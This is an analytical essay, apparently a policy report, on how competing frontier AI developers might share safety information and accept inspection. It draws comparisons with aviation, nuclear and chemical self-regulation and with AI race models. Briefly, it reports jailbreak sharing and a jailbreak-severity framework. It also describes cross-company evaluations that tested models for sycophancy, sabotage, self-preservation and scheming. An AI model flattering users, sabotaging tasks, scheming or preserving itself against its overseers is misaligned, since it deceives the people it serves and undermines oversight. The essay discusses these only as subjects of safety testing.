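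Pooled loss data can help a bank decide how much capital to hold or which controls to strengthen, but there seems to be no good evidence that members lose less than they otherwise would. Removing names also doesn't always hide which bank reported a loss. In January 2008 Société Générale announced a trading loss of €4.9 billion, and bankers would have recognised an entry of that size without a name.

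That weakness is more serious in AI. If only six developers pool their incident reports, one about an unusual product or a very large model may reveal its source. Removing names won't protect developers much, so they need enforceable limits on how rivals may use a report.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. According to the forum's *Membership* page, members must have the resources to develop or deploy such models, publish guidelines for managing the models' risks, have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and contribute money for at least three years.

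Members of the Frontier Model Forum fund its work through fees and have representatives on its board, which consists mostly of policy and public affairs executives. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue as $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. No Chinese developer belongs to the forum, and neither does Elon Musk's AI company, so an attacker who targets several members can still turn to developers outside it.

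All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about three subjects, listed in the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). The second is threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously. Before the agreement, the forum had tried out briefings for researchers at other companies on jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users.

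Members may use shared information only for listed purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a company may test its own model against a jailbreak that a rival has shared, or generate training data to close a known safety gap. It may not use the information to make its model more competitive. This rule addresses the fear that a rival will use a report to build a better product, which pilots reporting to NASA don't have.

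The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says this helped them strengthen their models and write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The forum also planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership. But it did not publish how many reports members had made, how many came from each member, or how many led to a fix. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had earlier found the details of implementation and use unclear.

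In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The technique, adversarial distillation, trains one model on another's answers without permission. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, told Congress that it is a security risk because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The argument is reasonable, but the companies would want to stop copying even if it posed no security risk. Their cooperation shows that members will share information through the forum when each is defending its own business, but it provides little evidence about whether they would admit to a failure that did not harm a rival.

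### Agreeing on how bad a jailbreak is

The Frontier Model Forum has perhaps done most to establish common terms. Its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs as of September 2026. The first, from October 2023, defined red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Later ones classified safety tests and described when a model's knowledge of biology should trigger stronger safeguards. Another proposed three levels of disclosure for the results of biological safety tests: public, limited to trusted experts, and private.

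A dispute in June 2026 showed why developers and governments also need a common measure. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored them on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went because they had no shared facts.

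In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a way to rate jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS, the system security teams use to score software vulnerabilities. The forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

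If two companies score the same jailbreak similarly, they can agree on which to fix first, and each can better judge whether the other is neglecting a serious one. The forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar scores, and it is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Executives from five of the six members endorsed the framework in the announcement, but nobody from Meta did. This may not be significant, since a company can use a framework without praising it. Still, a public endorsement would have been an easy way to make any support from Meta common knowledge.

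### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond exchanging reports and tested each other's publicly available models, then published their findings at the same time in August. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would assist with misuse, flatter users, sabotage tasks or try to preserve themselves in simulated situations. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned, and OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests.

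OpenAI tested how well Anthropic's Claude models resisted jailbreaks, whether they schemed, whether they put a developer's instructions above a user's, and how often they made things up. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Claude generally handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when it might be wrong.

A rival is a useful examiner because it knows where such models tend to fail and gains nothing by overlooking a weakness. Publishing the results gave each company, its customers and other developers the same information at once. In the payoff table, this makes careless work easier to notice and gives each firm better grounds for trusting the other. The results don't show how much either company spends on safety, though. The tests covered models that people were already using, so they couldn't stop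 an unsafe one from being released. And if two companies expect to test each other regularly, each may go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment.

In the same month as the exercise, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools after accusing it of breaking Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new models. The two companies were able to cooperate on testing during this dispute over access, as Askell and colleagues hoped competitors would.

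### What AI lacks that aviation has

| Step | US aviation | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI and Anthropic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual staff and airlines | Member companies | Each company on the other |
| Who removes names | NASA or MITRE | No published procedure | Nobody; the results name each model |
| Who may read | The public (ASRS); airlines see averages (ASIAS) | Members, and the public for some guidance | Everyone |
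| What comes back | Alerts, comparisons and remedies | Warnings, jailbreaks and guidance | Published test results |
| Protection | Limited immunity from the regulator | Limits on use, and safeguards for trade secrets and antitrust compliance | Agreement between the two companies |
| Published volume | More than two million reports (ASRS) | None | One set of tests from each company |

The largest difference is that many ASRS reports begin with the reporter's own mistake, while the examples in the forum's documents mostly concern attackers and what models can do. The forum's agreement could cover such mistakes, but the examples don't include an engineer who left a safeguard off during testing or a manager who shortened an evaluation. An engineer at an AI company also can't report a mistake directly to the forum, as a pilot can to NASA, because only the companies share information with it.

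The Frontier Model Forum has a neutral organisation between its members, but that organisation answers to the companies whose reports it handles. It also can't offer immunity. In the May 2026 brief, the forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly if members fear it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or competitive losses. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and on whether information they volunteer to the government could become public. Aviation took years to settle similar questions, and the forum's agreement was less than two years old in December 2026.

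AI has no equivalent of CAST to choose remedies, track whether each developer adopts them and compare the result with a target. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. That body might do some of this work. AI also lacks an equivalent of recordings from routine flights, which would let developers calculate how often their systems fail. Reports of failures don't give that rate, because a hundred failures could come from a thousand uses or a billion.

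### Whether talk changes anything without consequences

Developers could exchange reports for years and still cut corners. Theory predicts this in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because talking doesn't change the payoffs, and defecting still yields more. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises can be worthless even in a stag hunt. With *a* = 6, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1, a firm that plans to defect gets 5 if its rival cooperates and only 1 if it doesn't, so it too has a reason to promise cooperation.

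In experiments, communication has helped people coordinate. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues had students play a stag hunt repeatedly against changing partners. By the later rounds, pairs who couldn't communicate almost never reached the better outcome. About half did when one player could make a non-binding announcement of their choice beforehand, and about nine in ten did when both could. But unlike AI developers, the students had no lead to protect and no shareholders, and they knew their payoffs exactly.

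Besides collecting promises, a forum can change companies' behaviour by giving them information they lacked. A company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival can try it on its own model within the hour, so it doesn't have to trust the rival. If the jailbreak works and the repair takes little work, the company will probably make the repair for its own sake, even without a penalty for failing to.

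The objection is much stronger when the remedy would cost firms revenue. Suppose a report shows that every developer should delay its next model by two months. Each may believe the report, know that the others believe it, and still release on time to gain customers. Sharing can then help only if firms expect to keep dealing with each other, can see who delayed, and are prepared to respond to anyone who didn't. Otherwise, someone outside the forum has to require the delay. The near misses around Reagan National show that even an outside authority with good data may fail to act on it.

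Aviation also shows that regulators can protect people who report hazards and still act on the hazards. The FAA won't punish a pilot for an honest report to NASA, but it can still ground an unsafe plane or order every airline to install a warning system. Airlines must report accidents to the safety board, while staff can report near misses in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar division for AI, with mandatory reports for serious incidents and voluntary sharing for lesser ones. It wants the law to separate the two so that a voluntary report doesn't automatically trigger a mandatory one. That is sensible for near misses, as long as a developer can't avoid reporting a serious incident to the government by telling its competitors first.

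Outsiders can't yet check what happens to a member that ignores a warning. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the forum would enforce it. The commenter still sees value in a private channel, because companies may show rivals sensitive safety research they wouldn't publish. But if a developer learns through that channel that its new model has a dangerous flaw and releases the model anyway, customers and regulators may find out only after the flaw has caused harm.

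## What inspection and penalties add in nuclear power and chemicals

A developer gains less from ignoring a rival's warning if someone can inspect its work and penalize it. The nuclear power and chemical industries each tried to police themselves after a disaster, because companies feared that another accident at any one of them would hurt the whole industry. Nuclear utilities created a body that inspects every plant, backed by an insurer and a government regulator. Chemical companies wrote a code of conduct and for many years let each member assess its own compliance.

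The payoff table helps to explain why this might matter. Suppose an inspector catches a defecting firm with probability *q*, and the firm then pays a penalty *F*. Its payoff from defecting while its rivals cooperate falls from *c* to *c* − *qF*, so cooperating is at least as good when

*qF* ≥ *c* − *a*

With *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1, the expected penalty must be at least 2, so a penalty of 4 is enough if the inspector catches half of all violations. The firm then has no reason to defect even if it expects its rivals to, so it no longer has to trust them. If either the chance of detection *q* or the penalty *F* is zero, the expected penalty is zero. Inspection without a formal penalty can help only in other ways, for example by showing rivals which firms to stop cooperating with, or by finding faults that a firm would want to fix anyway.

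### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In October 1979, seven months after the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own safety standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every US company with a nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes their position, because a second serious accident at any plant might have turned the public and the government against all of them.

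INPO sends a team that includes staff from other utilities to each plant about every two years. The team spends around two weeks watching operators, checking maintenance and interviewing managers. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives of all member companies at a private annual meeting. An executive with a badly rated plant has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant endangers.

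A poor rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by the utilities it insures, considers INPO's ratings when it sets them. NEIL provides essentially all the property insurance for US nuclear plants, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). The law requires at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each site, so a utility that lost its cover would find it very hard to keep its plant open.

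INPO now has 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry, as its executive Jeff Place explains in Gallier's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Between visits, it monitors data from every plant and sorts them into four groups by how much attention they need. Just under 70% are in the group that needs the least, and INPO wants to raise that to 90% by 2030. Its board consists of utility chief executives, who Place says expect it to be demanding. INPO has a conflict of interest because it answers to the companies it inspects, but these executives also have reason to fear lenient inspections of each other's plants.

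### What happened at Peach Bottom

Embarrassment did not make every company improve. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for several years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not correct the problems. On 31 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the company to shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

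After the shutdown, in January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a harsh assessment that blamed senior management as well as the operators. The company's top two executives left that year, and the reactors began to restart in 1989. Place says that INPO can examine areas the NRC usually doesn't, such as the performance of a company's headquarters. At Peach Bottom, the NRC could stop the plant, and the industry's own experts could then say with some authority that replacing a few operators wouldn't fix the plant's problems.

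*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites Rees's description of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The possibility of this can affect a utility's decisions even if INPO seldom does it. Relying on the NRC for penalties also avoids the limits that antitrust law places on competitors punishing one another, since a government agency can revoke a licence.

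### Paying for another company's accident

Nuclear operators share some of the cost of an accident by law. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, which pays first if an accident harms the public. If that runs out, the operators of all the large reactors contribute to a common fund. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) gives the maximum contribution as $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, plus up to 5% more if claims exceed the fund. With 95 reactors taking part, this makes about $16.3 billion available:

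$500 million + 95 × $158.026 million × 1.05 ≈ $16.26 billion

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage to the public. Insurance at the site pays the first $0.5 billion, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $474 million for an accident at a plant it never owned or managed.

This gives every operator a financial interest in the others' safety, but it doesn't make the careless operator pay more. In the example, a company whose only reactor caused the accident would pay $47 million, the same as the operator of any other reactor and about 1% of the amount drawn from the fund. As with collective blame, spreading the loss weakens an operator's reason to be careful, although the company that caused the accident would still lose its plant and perhaps its licence.

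Utilities seem to have more to fear from a government that closes reactors or a public that refuses to accept them than from contributions to the fund, so the fund is probably not what persuaded them to pay for INPO. If the chance of such an accident were one in 1,000 per year, each reactor's expected contribution would be about $47,000 a year, too little to pay for one engineer. INPO has nearly four people for every US reactor, although some work on plants abroad. Even Three Mile Island led to only about $71 million in insurance payments for claims and litigation, too little to require contributions from other operators.

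### How much INPO improved safety

American reactors became much more reliable after INPO's founding. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. In 2020 INPO set a ten-year goal of halving the number of events that could lead to more serious ones, and Place says the industry has beaten its target every year.

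No similar American utilities stayed out of INPO, so there is no group to compare its members with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and later owners had strong financial reasons to keep plants running. Rees's favourable judgement rests on a detailed history of how INPO changed the industry. That history is good evidence that utilities took INPO seriously, but we can't use it to separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

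Inspectors can also miss serious problems. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Less than a centimetre of lining was holding in the pressurised coolant. The damage had developed over years in which both INPO and the NRC visited the plant.

### A code without inspectors

The chemical industry had as much reason as the nuclear industry to worry about its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the Bhopal disaster. In the late 1980s its main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

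Responsible Care had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to planning for emergencies. The codes specified what companies should work on but not what results they should achieve. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

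Some plants didn't even keep their promise to be open. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded and that 17% of those answered every question, which works out at about 19 plants.

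King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 chemical firms, between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. To compare different kinds of plant, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of each size and type would normally emit. They then measured how far each plant was above or below that level, and how quickly it improved.

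Members improved more slowly than non-members, by an average of 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. The difference was small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox found no sign in either analysis that membership helped.

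The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. The gap may have arisen because activists turned their attention to companies outside the programme. King and Lenox also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier.

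### Did membership make plants dirtier?

A company may join a programme because it already expects to have trouble cutting pollution, in which case the programme would not be the cause of its slow progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

Their method relies partly on pressures at a company's other plants. Suppose officials in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, which would also cover its plant in Louisiana, where officials have applied no new pressure. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes compared with that of similar plants outside the programme, membership is a likely cause.

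Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Plants in the study were reducing pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equals nearly four years of lost progress. Members may have relied on the programme's reputation to protect them from critics and put less effort into reducing emissions.

The size of the increase is less certain than the lack of improvement. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no average change in most of its tests and increases of 7% to 9% in a few. The method also assumes that pressure on one plant doesn't directly affect pollution at another. The programme would look worse than it was if Dow moved polluting work from New Jersey to Louisiana, and better than it was if Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant.

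The same economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants each year.

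The smaller figure seems easier to believe. If 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year was a 69.3% reduction, members would otherwise have had about 4.3. Li and colleagues counted 0.64 per 100 at non-member plants between 1995 and 2010, although their sample and most of their years were different. They also found no significant benefit from membership in that later period. Perhaps the programme helped at first and other companies then caught up.

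Still, a code could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion injures a company's own workers, destroys its equipment and stops production, so managers have good reason to follow advice on preventing one. Much of the harm from emissions falls on people outside the company, who may not know where the pollution came from. Both results come from the same programme, with the same members and no penalties, so comparing them is better than comparing two industries.

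### Why dirty firms joined

King and Lenox also found that firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to join Responsible Care. Economists call it adverse selection when a programme attracts the members most likely to damage it. Large, well-known companies joined too, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Suppose joining an industry code costs a firm 2 and reduces its expected losses from lawsuits and protests by a fifth, because outsiders assume that members are responsible. A clean firm expects to lose 5, so joining would save it only 1, which is less than the fee. A dirty firm expects to lose 40, so it saves 8 and joins. If nobody checks whether it follows the code, it can keep that saving without spending the 10 that compliance would cost.

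If the association expelled members that didn't comply, membership would cost the dirty firm 12 in total, so the firm would stay out unless compliance brought it at least 4 in other benefits. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports a comparison of four trade association programmes that fits this reasoning. The programmes that had expelled members avoided adverse selection, and those that hadn't were less successful. With only four programmes, other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

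Voluntary environmental programmes in general have a similar record. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides studied more than 30,000 firms and found that non-participants performed 7.7% better than participants, according to EPOnline's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008).

Expelling a company protects the programme's reputation more than it protects the public. A chemical company that leaves its trade association can keep making chemicals, and an accident at its plant can still harm the whole industry. A nuclear utility that left its industry body couldn't escape scrutiny so easily, because it would still need insurance and a licence.

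### Outside certification with little to fear

The chemical industry eventually added independent checks. Its association approved outside certification in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to have an auditor certify their management systems, and they must renew the certificate every three years.

Third-party certification did not measurably reduce pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at members' plants with those at other chemical plants before and after certification was introduced. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, it found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant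 effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

Inspection may still be useful despite these results. Accidents are rare enough that the second study could have missed a modest improvement. The auditors also certified procedures, which a company can follow carefully while emitting as much as before. In terms of the payoff table, certification may have raised *q*, the chance of catching a company that ignored the code, but it did little to raise *F*, the penalty. A member didn't lose its certificate just for emitting more than the industry average, and losing it wouldn't have closed a plant.

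The programme may still have been valuable to its members. The drop in share-price spillovers that Barnett and King found came years before certification, when members were cutting pollution no faster than non-members.

### What might explain the difference

Penalties are the most obvious difference between the two industries, and Peach Bottom suggests that they mattered. The utility knew INPO's opinion of its plant, and knew that other executives did too, but the problems continued until the NRC shut the plant down. In Tuck's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective programmes combine pressure from governments or outside groups, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. The certification studies suggest that impartial checks accomplish little without that pressure. But the fall in chemical accidents, if it was real, shows that a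 programme can help without penalties when companies already want the result.

Nuclear utilities were also fewer and more alike than chemical companies. INPO began with more than 50 utilities, most of which ran similar reactors, so it could compare plants and spread good practices among them. Chemical companies made everything from industrial gases to synthetic fibres, so their plants were harder to compare. King and Lenox still managed to do so by using public data to rank plants against others of the same size and type. The association could have done the same and shown the results to its members' chief executives.

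The effect of competition is harder to judge. In 1979 most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety from their customers. A utility therefore lost few sales by helping another utility run its reactor well. A chemical company that spent more on pollution control, however, could lose business to a cheaper rival.

From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with those that weren't sold. She found that safety didn't get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. This suggests that competition doesn't destroy a safety system that already has inspectors and a strong regulator. It doesn't show that competitors would have built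 such a system themselves, and the electricity companies weren't racing to release a new kind of reactor.

It also matters how easily others can see a failure, but they need a reason to respond. A federal reporting law made chemical emissions public in the late 1980s, yet members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members. At Davis-Besse, the operator, INPO and the regulator all had strong reasons to prevent an accident but didn't see the corrosion in time.

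Besides supplying a threat, the government supported INPO by giving its accreditation a role in regulation. The NRC requires training programmes for plant staff, and utilities meet this requirement through INPO accreditation. An independent board renews each accreditation every six years, and at least three of the five members who decide a case come from outside the nuclear utilities. Chemical companies also faced government inspectors, but those inspectors enforced the law, not the industry's code.

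We can't tell from two industries which of these conditions was essential, because the nuclear industry had nearly all of them in 1979 and the chemical industry had few. The outcomes aren't comparable either. Researchers could compare Responsible Care members with non-members, but the evidence for INPO's success comes from trends and a detailed history. Jennifer Nash also observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where citizens and governments already distrusted the industry, so looking only at industries with such programmes doesn't show what a trusted industry would do.

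### The offshore oil industry's version

A third disaster gave the offshore oil industry a chance to copy INPO. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The well's main owner, BP, eventually paid more than $60 billion. The US government also halted deepwater drilling for several months, so companies that had nothing to do with the accident lost money too.

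In January 2011 the presidential commission on the spill recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO. It wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group, because lobbying for lighter rules could conflict with setting strict standards. Two months later the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety as part of API.

The Center's members have outside auditors check their safety management systems, and they share incident data, which the Center publishes without naming companies. This is closer to Responsible Care after 2005 than to INPO. No single industry-wide insurer backs the Center, and BP had largely insured itself. Oil companies also compete for drilling rights and protect their technology, so they have more to lose than utilities did by letting rivals inspect their work.

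The government supplied some of what the Center lacked. In 2011 it made safety management systems compulsory for offshore operators, and it later required them to use outside auditors accredited by the Center. These rules apply to non-members too, so, as with INPO, it is hard to tell how much the Center itself contributes. Major blowouts are also so rare that a few years without one don't prove much. The case does show that competitors won't necessarily accept inspections as demanding as INPO's, even after a terrible accident and with a strong common interest.

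### Which conditions AI developers share

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | A few dozen | About 1,500 in the 1990s | A handful, plus developers of open models |
| Likeness | Mostly similar reactors | Very different products | Similar methods and weaknesses |
| Competition | Little when INPO began | Direct | Direct, with frequent new models |
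| Failures hard to see | Hidden wear in equipment | Gradual pollution | Breaches and flaws inside the company |
| Paying for a rival's accident | Required by law | No common fund | No common fund |
| Power behind the industry's standards | NRC and a common insurer | Expulsion, never used | Occasional government intervention |

Like nuclear utilities, AI developers are few, use similar technology and fear that one disaster could bring restrictions on all of them. An inspector who understood one company's models could learn to examine another's fairly quickly. But AI developers compete as chemical companies do, and a company that leaves a voluntary arrangement can still sell its models. Much of the harm from an AI failure may fall on outsiders, as with pollution. The operator of the Australian Medicare portal did not know about OpenAI's breach until the company reported it.

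The start-ups now designing reactors may resemble AI developers more closely than the utilities of 1979 did, because they are competing for investors and customers. Gallier asked Place whether this made it harder for them to work with INPO. Place replied that they understandably want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements so that they can talk. INPO has hardly communicated with some of them, especially those building very small reactors. The start-ups share the utilities' interest in avoiding an accident, and Place says INPO tries to make them aware of it.

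INPO has more influence over some of these newcomers than others. Those that seek a licence under the NRC's established rules must meet its training requirements, which gives them a reason to deal with INPO early. Others are building their first reactors under a Department of Energy pilot programme, and Place says INPO hasn't yet decided what it will do there. AI developers are usually like the second group, because they can release a model without first satisfying an inspector from their own industry. An AI version of INPO would therefore have to persuade each company to accept inspections.

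## Whether norms set early can outlast a race

Companies may accept inspections, or any other safety norm, more readily before one of them has a lead to protect. The nuclear and chemical industries waited for a disaster before adopting such norms, whereas OpenAI advised AI developers in a 2019 post to start early. But companies give up little by following a norm while a lead is worth little, so compliance in the first years is weak evidence that the norm will last.

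### The case for starting early

Before a race takes shape, no firm knows whether it will lead. Suppose four firms consider a rule that the leader must wait for outside tests before each release. Under the rule, the leader would lose 20, and every firm, including the leader, would gain 8 from fewer incidents. If all four are equally likely to lead, each expects to lose 5 and gain 8, so all of them will agree. Once one firm is clearly ahead, it expects a net loss of 12 and will object.

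The first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives this argument some support. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which would be so powerful that each team would skimp on safety if that helped it finish first. Extra teams and greater enmity between them could increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as teams learn more about each other, because a team that knows a rival is close behind may take a risk it would have avoided if it were less sure.

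But firms that don't yet know who will lead usually don't know what will go wrong either. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting where a working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. The conditions ranged from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Everyone in the group was sceptical of the idea, but Conitzer thinks they were imagining different outcomes.

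A norm that firms write early, when they know little about later models, may be too specific or too vague. If it names particular tests, those tests may miss the dangers of later models. If it asks only for "adequate" testing, each firm can decide what that means, and the norm may survive for years because nobody can show that anyone has broken it. Firms could partly avoid both problems by agreeing on a procedure instead, including who examines a new model, what they may see and how often firms revise the tests.

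Another reason to start early is that firms have less invested in unsafe practice. Conitzer compares developers to two neighbours who share a house that may contain extremely flammable materials. If it does, candles in either apartment will burn down the whole house. Someone living there alone would never take the risk. But if one neighbour lights candles every night, the other gains nothing by giving them up. Conitzer suggests that the neighbours could have drifted into this habit when candles were tiny and harmless, and kept it when shops began to sell only large ones.

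The trap depends on how the risks combine. Suppose going ahead is worth 1 to a firm and causes expected damage of 1.5 to each of two firms. If a second firm going ahead adds no damage, each firm gets −0.5 when both go ahead, and a firm that stops alone gets −1.5. Neither wants to stop first, although both would get 0 if neither went ahead. If the damage adds up instead, each gets −2 when both go ahead, so a firm does better by stopping whatever its rival does. Bad habits are therefore most dangerous when one careless firm is enough to cause the disaster.

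An early norm might create a good habit, which could work in the same way. But the habit may not carry over to a much more dangerous technology. Years of checking chatbots for harmful answers would give companies practice in cooperating, but they would still have to work out what to do with a system that can run its own research.

Finally, firms may find it hard to leave a standard once others have built on it. Customers may have written it into their contracts, and insurers may expect it. This argument is stronger for technical standards than for safety. A company whose plugs don't fit standard sockets loses sales immediately, while a developer that shortens its safety tests loses nothing until someone notices. Even substantial penalties for leaving may not deter a developer when a lead over its rivals becomes much more valuable. Whether an early norm lasts then depends on what rivals can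 see and how they respond.

### Racing ahead of safety

Fudenberg and Koh study this problem with two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The threshold stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparations, and neither firm can change it.

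There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk stays the same or rises as the leader gets further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because the leader's existing model remains too capable until the threshold rises to its level.

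A firm's profit grows at the rate *α* as its own capability increases and falls at the smaller rate *β* as its rival's does. Firms discount future profits at the rate *r*. Two firms that start level on the threshold could race at full speed or pace themselves by moving forward only as fast as the threshold. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

and racing forever is worth

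1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

where *λ* is the effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising risk. Pacing is worth more when *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth in profit that both firms would get from racing.

A firm needs a stronger reason to slow down if its rival will race regardless. A firm that slows down gives up its own growth, while the rival's growth still reduces its profit. Both firms racing therefore remains an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing course alone, until *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*.

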